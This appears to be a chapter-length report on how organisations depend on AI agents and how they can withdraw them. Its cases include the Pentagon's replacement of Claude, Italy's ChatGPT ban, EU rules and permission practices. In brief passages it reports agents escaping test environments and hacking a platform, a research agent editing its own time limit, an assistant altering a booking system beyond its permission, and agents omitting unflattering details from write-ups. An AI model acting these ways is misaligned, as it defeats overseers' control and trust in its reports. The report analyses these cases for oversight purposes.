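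The military was using Claude in the war with Iran. Its main task was to sift through intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them, according to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes this use in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as closer to a chatbot than to an agent that acts freely. Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons.

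Most of this case therefore concerns an AI system that people consulted, at level 1 or 2 on the Knight scale of autonomy. But Air Force Times reported in March that some staff had built agents to search large amounts of data, and that people across the Pentagon wrote software with Claude Code.

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon's objection was partly about dependence. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, feared that Claude might work out a mission's purpose and stop partway through. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. President Trump told most other federal agencies to stop immediately, according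 to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Pentagon got longer because Claude was already built into military platforms.

### Slow orders and slower users

Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September.

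Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how slowly the order reached contractors. The Air Force didn't issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July, its research laboratory sent contractors a notice telling them to remove everything by 1 September. Contractors that first learned of the order from this notice had 54 days left, although the laboratory had told some of them earlier.

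Many contractors could not easily tell whether they were using Claude, because software companies build on one another's products and an application may rely on Claude without its buyer knowing. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) cites a lawyer who said that a firm's software might also contain open-source code from Anthropic. The Pentagon had the same difficulty with its own staff, and in February it was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Claude. An organisation needs a record of where it uses a system before it can withdraw that system, and the record is much easier to keep from the start.

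Some users deliberately delayed removing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. Contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

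This was a reasonable bet. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two legal designations against Anthropic. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, four days before the deadline, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). People who think an order may not last have a reason to keep the old system ready, which makes the removal slower and less complete.

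One official said that staff who had complied early were now doing some data searches by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. Developers who moved to another supplier would lose the agents they had made. Maven, the military's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, relied on prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, so Palantir, which makes Maven, would have to rebuild parts of it. These accounts come from anonymous sources in the first weeks, when most users still had Claude, so they are better evidence of what people expected to lose than of what they eventually lost.

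Davies could grant exemptions only for critical operations with "no viable alternative". She also told officials to prioritise the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, where a fault or a clumsy replacement could do the most harm.

For months, the Pentagon fought a war with the help of a product that Davies's first memo called an "unacceptable supply chain risk". A system is indispensable if its users keep it running despite serious doubts about it. But these doubts may not have been serious. Davies left the first memo's phrase out of her April memo, and Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, describes a legal brief in which 17 former officials call the designation a pretext for punishing Anthropic. The appeals court's majority, however, found the designation reasonable. If the former officials are right,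 the Pentagon's continued use of Claude is weak evidence of how much risk it would have accepted to keep the system.

### How long did the replacement take?

Before the ban, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might wait three months or longer for a comparable tool on its classified networks. They thought replacing the capability could take a year or more. In March Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving away from the tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI,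 Google and xAI in early June.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said of Claude, "It's already been replaced", and added that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). By these accounts the removal took about seven months, which is longer than the most optimistic forecast and much shorter than the most pessimistic.

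Michael's 90% is hard to interpret. He did not say whether he was counting users, programs or the amount of work, and the department began the year without knowing how much it used Claude. The remaining 10% may also have been the hardest part.

Officials and reporters disagree about when Maven, the most important system, moved off Claude. Michael said in September that Palantir's work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources reportedly said Claude was in Maven until about the start of October. Both could be right if Michael meant that the new models were working and the BBC's sources meant that the old one was still installed. Some units may also have switched later than others. If Claude remained in full use until October, the Pentagon's best-known AI system was among the last to move, and Michael's account was far too optimistic. He had reason to make the change sound easy, as did Sankar,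 whose company sells Maven.

Saunders's forecast may have been too long because he was describing the replacement of a whole system, whereas Palantir kept Maven and changed the model inside it. A source close to the company told Scientific American that swapping models is simple. The slow part is rewiring everything people have built around the old model. Each new model also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

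The Pentagon has not published a measure of the work it lost. Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. In March an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The two accounts may differ because the models improved in between, or because the two men were talking about different tasks.

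One anonymous official said they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email. The twelvefold difference therefore shows how much more a user can depend on AI when it works as an agent, not how much the Pentagon lost when it lost access to Claude.

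A change of model can also weaken oversight for a while. People who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers need checking. Its replacement makes different mistakes, and at first users may keep checking for the old ones. The most experienced users have the most to relearn. An organisation that replaces a suspect agent should therefore expect people to miss more of the new agent's errors in the first weeks.

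### More suppliers and more AI

The Pentagon replaced one supplier with several and never tried to do without capable AI, so the case tested its vendor dependence but not its class dependence. Michael said relying on one model was a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier could fall behind its rivals. On 31 August the department added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, quotes an official who said the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock".

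Class dependence probably grew in the same months. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it had by then replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data-analysis systems. The older systems might have served as a fallback, but they become less useful once people stop using and maintaining them. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its Maven licence on 1 October. One official had told staff not to bring any product to a meeting unless they had run it through AI at least once.

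The department may also have exchanged one kind of vendor dependence for another, since it can now choose among models but more of its work runs through Palantir. Replacing Maven would mean finding new software for over 100,000 people, a much larger task than replacing a model inside it.

Smaller organisations changed models faster. Within days of the ban, an investor said ten defence start-ups had stopped using Claude for military work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The developers in Hua's study also switched easily when they lost Fable 5, but they had barely started using it and had no security approvals to wait for. Dependence on a vendor therefore seems to come less from the model than from the approvals, workflows and habits an organisation builds around it.

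The few data searches that went back to Excel are the closest this case comes to a test of class dependence. A wider return to manual work would have been much harder. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that used to take days. He was speaking from outside the Pentagon, and people still took part in the decisions. If he was roughly right, analysts without AI could have examined only some of the targets and would have had to choose which ones.

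### Outages last too short a time

AI outages come without notice but usually end before anyone has organised a replacement. Claude had several outages in early 2026. After an outage on 29 September, most of its services recovered within an hour.

The firm in the earlier illustration would lose about $3,750 of output if its agent stopped for one working hour, which is 60% of an hour's share of $1 million a month at 160 working hours a month. Removing the agent for good would lose the firm $1.8 million of output, as much as 480 such hours. Staff could also make up some of the lost hour later in the day.

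Frequent short outages may leave an organisation less prepared for a long one. If switching to manual work takes two hours and most outages last one hour, it makes sense to wait. Staff then never practise the manual process, and they will probably wait through the first hours of a serious failure too. Complaints during an outage are evidence of annoyance and delay, but they come from users who expect the service back that afternoon.

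Records of what people produce during an outage are more useful. The call-centre workers Yao describes coped well when their assistant went down, but they had still been talking to customers themselves while they used it. A programmer whose agent has written the whole program would have much less knowledge of the work to rely on.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order restricting OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. Programmers elsewhere in Europe kept access, so economists could compare them with programmers in Italy. This is a natural experiment because the programmers had no say in who lost access, even though nobody assigned them at random.

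In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy lost access to ChatGPT, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so some developers may have recovered by regaining access. Some of the initial drop may also have come from developers spending time looking for a way around the block instead of programming.

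Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and reports different results. Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* reports no significant overall effect. Together, these findings suggest that most Italian developers could manage without ChatGPT for a month.

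The developers lost a much weaker tool than today's agents. ChatGPT was four months old, and programmers mostly copied text into it and copied code out. It could not open a repository, run tests or submit a change. Firms had not cut junior posts because of it or accumulated code that only an agent understood. Developers could keep using other coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot.

In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on early AI tools and found productivity gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled trials, but generally smaller gains in natural experiments in ordinary workplaces. They take this as a sign that organisations had trouble fitting the tools into their work. Those organisations had little to lose when a tool disappeared. The same ban today would do far more harm at a firm like OpenAI, where agents write nearly everything, though probably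 not at a firm that still uses AI only to answer questions.

### Waymo leaves the freeway

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year. It said there had been no collisions or injuries. A week later its taxis were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

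This fallback worked because most of the service did not need the freeway. Passengers could often take a slower route in the same car, and anyone in a hurry could still find a human driver. Because the restriction caused little disruption, it was also easier for California to act before anyone was hurt. Removing the whole fleet would have been a bigger decision, since passengers would have had to find half a million other rides a week.

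Firms can restrict AI agents in the same way. A shop could stop its support agent from issuing refunds but still let it answer questions, and Anthropic did something similar when it cut off internet access in its internal evaluations. This works only if the firm can separate the risky work from the rest. Freeways are easy to identify, but a software company that wanted to bar its agent from risky changes would first have to define them, which is hard because even a small change to the wrong file can bring down a whole system.

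### Comparing the removals

The four cases differ most in how much notice people had and in what they could use instead.

| Case | Notice | Substitute | Work lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months, later extended to seven | No frontier model on classified networks at first; later, models from other suppliers | No published figure; some searches went back to Excel | About seven months |
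| Claude outage, 29 September 2026 | None | Waiting, or another company's model | At most about an hour's work for most users | About an hour |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Almost none | Other tools, or ways around the block | About half of output for two working days in one study; no significant overall effect in other research | Days, during a four-week ban |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Little or none | City streets and human drivers | Freeway rides only | City rides never stopped |

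None of these organisations or users had to give up every capable AI system for long. METR's trial did forbid all AI on some tasks, but many developers avoided the trial. The table is therefore mostly evidence about replacing a system or waiting for it to return, and it does not prove that a firm's staff could do the work without AI.

The Pentagon could also keep using the old system while it prepared the new one, an advantage that an organisation with a dangerous agent might lack. A phase-out makes removal cheaper but gives a fault more time to do harm. In the earlier illustration, stopping the agent at once costs $2 million, and a real fault would do $5 million of harm. Suppose that harm would build up evenly over a year, and that six months' notice would let the firm replace the agent for the $0.2 million switching cost without losing any output. If the fault is real, the phase-out still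 allows $2.5 million of harm. The table gives the average cost of each choice.

| Chance that the fault is real | Keep the agent | Phase it out over six months | Stop it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.25m | $0.33m | $2m |
| 50% | $2.5m | $1.45m | $2m |
| 90% | $4.5m | $2.45m | $2m |

With these figures, a phase-out is the cheapest choice when the chance of a fault is between 8% and 72%. Above 72%, stopping at once is cheapest, despite the disruption. If the firm couldn't phase the agent out, it would keep it until the chance of a fault reached 40%, so the option of gradual replacement lets it act on much weaker evidence.

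The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about the terms of use, so the Pentagon could wait. If it had learned in March that Claude was putting false information into intelligence summaries, seven months would have been far too long to wait. The only other large generative model on its classified networks was less capable, so during a war, analysts would have had to rely on that model or read many more of the reports themselves.

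## Who can order a widely used agent to be stopped?

The Pentagon could replace Claude in about seven months partly because other customers kept using it, which left other suppliers with spare capacity. If thousands of organisations had to stop using the same agent in the same week, each would find it harder to replace. Nobody could order all of them to stop, because suppliers, customers and governments each hold only part of the power to stop an agent.

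### When everyone stops at once

Suppose the firm in the earlier illustration can replace its agent with 20 temporary workers, and staffing agencies can train 2,000 people a week. If only this firm stops its agent, it recovers after a week and loses about $140,000 of output. If 1,000 such firms stop together, the agencies can serve only 100 of them a week, so the average firm waits five and a half weeks and loses about $760,000. With $5 million of harm at stake in each firm, the threshold for stopping rises from about 3% to 15%, although nothing inside the firms has changed.

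Switching to a rival agent has a similar limit, because the rival needs enough computing power for all the new customers. Firms also depend on one another. A shop that uses no agents may still have empty shelves if its wholesaler's agent stops.

A fault in a shared model also does more harm, because it can affect all the model's users at once. A government that discovers such a fault therefore has more reason to order a stop. But the stop will also do more damage, even though no firm will be at a disadvantage to a rival that kept the same agent.

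### Who holds which part of the power

| Who | What they can stop | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its model, for all the customers it serves directly | Lost revenue, little knowledge of what each customer would suffer, and no way to recall downloaded copies |
| Customer | Its own use of the agent | It may not know which of its products contain the model, and it cannot stop anyone else |
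| State | Suppliers and customers subject to its laws | It needs a legal basis, usually learns of faults from others, and has little authority abroad |

The supplier can act fastest but may not know whether a customer uses its model to write advertisements or to admit hospital patients. It can hold back a new model more easily than it can stop one already in use, because nobody relies on the new one yet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one.

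A government can also act quickly. The United States did when it cut off Fable 5, but developers had barely started using that model and could switch to another. An order covering every capable model after years of use would be far more disruptive.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Dependence could also weaken people's control over institutions much larger than a firm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

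1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems need their work.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike, for example, has little force when the employer can use agents instead.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
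5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that make it easier.
6. People could eventually become unable to influence what happens to them, and in the worst case unable to meet their basic needs.

About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can reliably buy things like coffee because someone needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would go elsewhere by default, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

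States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that relies on skilled workers for revenue has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on soldiers cannot treat the population that supplies them too badly. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Elections might continue in such a state, but officials would lose less by ignoring the result.

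This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacement more likely even before AI can do the work.

The argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people in most roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment would be permanent only if all realistic ways back disappeared. This is similar to applying the test of a working fallback to a whole society.

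### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go no faster than people and organisations change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

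They also expect organisations to stay in control. People would spend more of their working time supervising AI, but they could rely on audits, automatic cut-offs and limits on what a system may access rather than read everything it produced. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep control, because a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

Software has changed much faster than factories did, at least at Google and Anthropic, where AI came to write most of the new code within about two years. But releases rose much more slowly than the amount of code because humans were still a bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

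The evidence on human control is mixed. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank kept or restored human staff when automation disappointed them, and California kept Waymo's taxis off freeways without shutting down the service. But Anthropic replaced most approval prompts with a second AI model, which stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as better control, though Kulveit and colleagues could point out that it leaves people with less to do and makes the company more dependent on AI.

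There is little sign so far that governments have stopped needing people or listening to voters. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in November and are stressing the need to regulate AI. The fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fits the gradual disempowerment argument, but it falls far short of letting a state ignore its citizens.

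Narayanan and Kapoor therefore describe most organisations today more accurately, while software companies and AI laboratories look more like what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Slow adoption does not refute their longer-term argument, though, because whether organisations keep control matters more than how fast they adopt AI. A society that took 40 years to hand over its work could still end up without a fallback if nobody maintained one.

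### What the law requires

Existing laws cover some agents because of what they do and some suppliers because of whom they serve.

| Rule | What it covers | Provision for stopping | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, including some agents | A human overseer must be able to interrupt the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
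| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Suppliers of models such as Claude and GPT | The European Commission can tell a supplier to restrict or withdraw a model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | Firms need exit plans, and authorities can make them suspend a critical supplier's service | Since January 2025 |
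| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to finance | Regulators can restrict or forbid their services to financial firms | Since January 2025, but only for designated suppliers |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, reject or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The overseer must also be able to keep in mind that people tend to trust machines too much. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but agreed in June to postpone them.

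*Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its supplier intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that writes a retailer's software would normally not be, even if both used the same model. The Act's categories depend on what a system could do to people's safety and rights, not on how hard it would be to remove. Article 14 therefore leaves out most software engineering, the field that came to rely on agents first.

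DORA deals with dependence more directly. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, a financial firm must have a documented and tested plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. A bank would need such a plan for an agent that processes payments, but probably not for one that drafts advertisements. A plan to switch to another company's agent could satisfy the rule, so it does little about dependence on agents as a class.

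European supervisors also oversee the suppliers they consider critical. Their first list, in November 2025, included 19 suppliers, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a listed supplier leaves serious risks unresolved, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service. The authorities must first consider whether the suspension would endanger the firms' operations, which makes the power harder to use when banks rely heavily on the supplier.

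The UK regime also regulates suppliers instead of agents. A designated supplier must test how it would handle serious disruption and prepare for an orderly end to its services. But in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. Even after designation, the rules would cover only services to finance, so a model that many hospitals used would need another regulator.

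### Why stop buttons fit agents poorly

A stop button works best on a machine that stays in one place and becomes safe when it stops. Stopping an agent in the middle of a long task may leave its work in an unsafe state. If an agent stops after moving 6,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new system, neither system has a complete set. To reach a safe state, staff have to finish the move or undo it, using either another agent or a procedure they have practised.

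It can also be unclear who should stop an agent. One company may supply the model, another build the agent and a third use it, and the agent may pass some of its work to a fourth company's agent. If the third company stops its agent, the fourth company's may keep running. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the EU AI Act assumes systems have clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined human roles, and that these assumptions fit agents poorly. Stopping an agent can still prevent further damage, but someone has to decide beforehand what should happen to unfinished work.

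### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are not asking anyone to slow down yet, and they say that neither companies nor countries want to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171.

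The letter is also relevant to the gradual disempowerment argument, because AI companies have a reason to listen to their researchers while they need their work, and would have less reason if agents could replace them. But the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter was more than a staff protest.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also set "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. After training a model more capable than any before it, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei also suggested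 letting the government block training or releases.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, and says this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

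A waiting period disrupts a laboratory's work much less than withdrawing an agent, because researchers can keep using the previous model. For the same reason, it slows progress only a little. It does give researchers time to find faults in the new model before they rely on it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use an existing model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research, but they suggest that waits of this length would provide much less time than the year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain.

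In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks that only stopping would be safe and that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. If, as he supposes, six more generations of models came between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous system, six such waits would total 84 days.

On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover it. The groups also cite the companies' own warnings about their technology.

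California's unfair competition law lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, but private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property. The groups may struggle to show this when much of the harm they fear hasn't happened yet. An order would also bind only the companies in the case.

Amodei's waiting period and the lawsuit's main demand concern new models, so firms would keep the agents they already use and would not need their fallbacks. A government that found a serious fault in an existing agent would have to rely on other powers.

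### Regulatory capture and competition with China

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the many businesses building small custom models cannot. If an audit cost $5 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a company with $10 million would spend 50%. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doubts that the industry should design it, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

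Sacks's objection is strongest against audits that every developer must pay for. Congress could exempt small developers, though safety advocates warn that small models can be dangerous, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it mainly restrains the company with the most capable new model while its rivals catch up. Anthropic could still benefit overall if the plan's other requirements kept new competitors out.

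Competition with China is the main argument against stopping altogether. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen found that Amodei's first call for a slowdown, made eleven weeks earlier, had produced no new laws.

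Competition with China is a much better reason to keep developing new models than to keep a faulty agent running. If American insurers stopped using an agent that mishandled claims, Chinese laboratories would be no closer to building a better model. Cyber defence is the exception, because foreign attackers would not have to stop using their own agents.

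## How can an organisation rely on agents and keep the ability to stop them?

Outside finance, few rules require a firm to plan for losing its agent, so the firm is mostly responsible for preserving its own ability to stop using it. It can start when it sets the agent's permissions on the first day, and later practise working without the agent.

### Limit what the agent can do

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber-security agency, warned about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. If the system had let the assistant change only its own user's bookings, the other customer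 would have kept their place.

Tight permissions mainly help a firm correct an agent's mistakes, because they keep those mistakes small and reversible. A firm can also make some actions easier to undo, for example by archiving records instead of deleting them or by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other national cyber agencies, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, then widening that access in stages. A separate identity also makes an agent easier to withdraw, because the firm can cancel its access without locking out anyone else. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* highlights the guidance's advice to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

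The agent must not be able to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe tests of a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When some experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

People also loosen limits themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written rules letting some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything, so they left almost no limit in place. Anthropic's automated check ignores these broad rules. At Anthropic, the check also stopped Claude from granting full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing.

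Narrow permissions take time to maintain, since someone has to update them whenever the agent's work changes. The evidence for them comes mostly from incidents like these, not from controlled trials.

### Ask people about plans and serious steps

Some actions are too useful to forbid but too risky to leave to the agent. Requiring human approval for them can preserve people's ability to correct the agent, if there are few enough requests for people to read. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. However, users question plans much more often than single actions.

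Suppose an agent carries out 20 plans a day, totalling 2,000 actions. A person who spent five seconds reviewing each action would need about 2 hours and 45 minutes. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the person could instead spend three minutes on each plan and one minute on each of the 16 irreversible actions, which would take 76 minutes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when its automated check is turned on.

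Approval fails when the reviewer stops thinking, or when the agent departs from the approved plan. In their 2026 paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that they review related changes together once the agent has finished a unit of work. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving.

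A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the work they check. Someone who misses several may need a break, a different task or more training. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the results to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

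### Keep records that a newcomer could use

Before the Pentagon could remove Claude, it had to ask its own commands how much they used it. A firm with good records doesn't have to ask, and it depends less on the engineer who set up the agent.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "takeoverability" for whether a new person with authority can find out what is running, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents and restore the service. The paper treats a temporary absence separately. If the person in charge is away for a day, the system should be able to continue safely, do less or wait.

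Records help an organisation both monitor agents and withdraw them, but raw logs are a poor substitute for a short guide. ASD warns that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured. A newcomer needs to know which agents are running, what each can access, who may stop it, which other systems rely on it and what to do with unfinished work. When a supplier provides the agent, some records may be on the supplier's computers, so Passi and Singh recommend securing a right to see the records of any incident.

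Most of the work is keeping the guide up to date. An agent could do this, but the agents in Epoch AI's research test left unflattering details out of their write-ups, so a person should check the guide against the raw logs. The firm can test the guide by asking an employee from another team to use it to stop a copy of the agent and restore the service without other help.

### Keep a second supplier ready

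An organisation can stop an agent more easily if a second supplier's agent is ready to replace it. In the earlier illustration, a rival agent that could take over within half a month reduced the threshold for stopping from 40% to 7%. To keep a rival ready, a firm has to pay for both agents, give the second some real work and maintain instructions and tools that suit both. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends connecting applications to models through an intermediate layer, so that the firm can change models without rewriting each application. The firm may have to give up features that only one supplier offers.

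The Pentagon's experience supports this approach, since Palantir was able to keep Maven and change the model inside it. A bankruptcy, a price rise or a government ban usually affects one supplier, and its rivals can take over the work. But suppliers train their models on much of the same material, so the models can have the same faults.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how often different agents fail together. They gave agents from several companies the same specification for a missile-defence program, got 48 programs good enough to study, and ran them on the same million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a firm that gives two agents the same unclear instructions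 may get the same mistake from both. In a 1986 experiment, programs written by 27 human programmers also tended to fail together, so human substitutes are not fully independent either.

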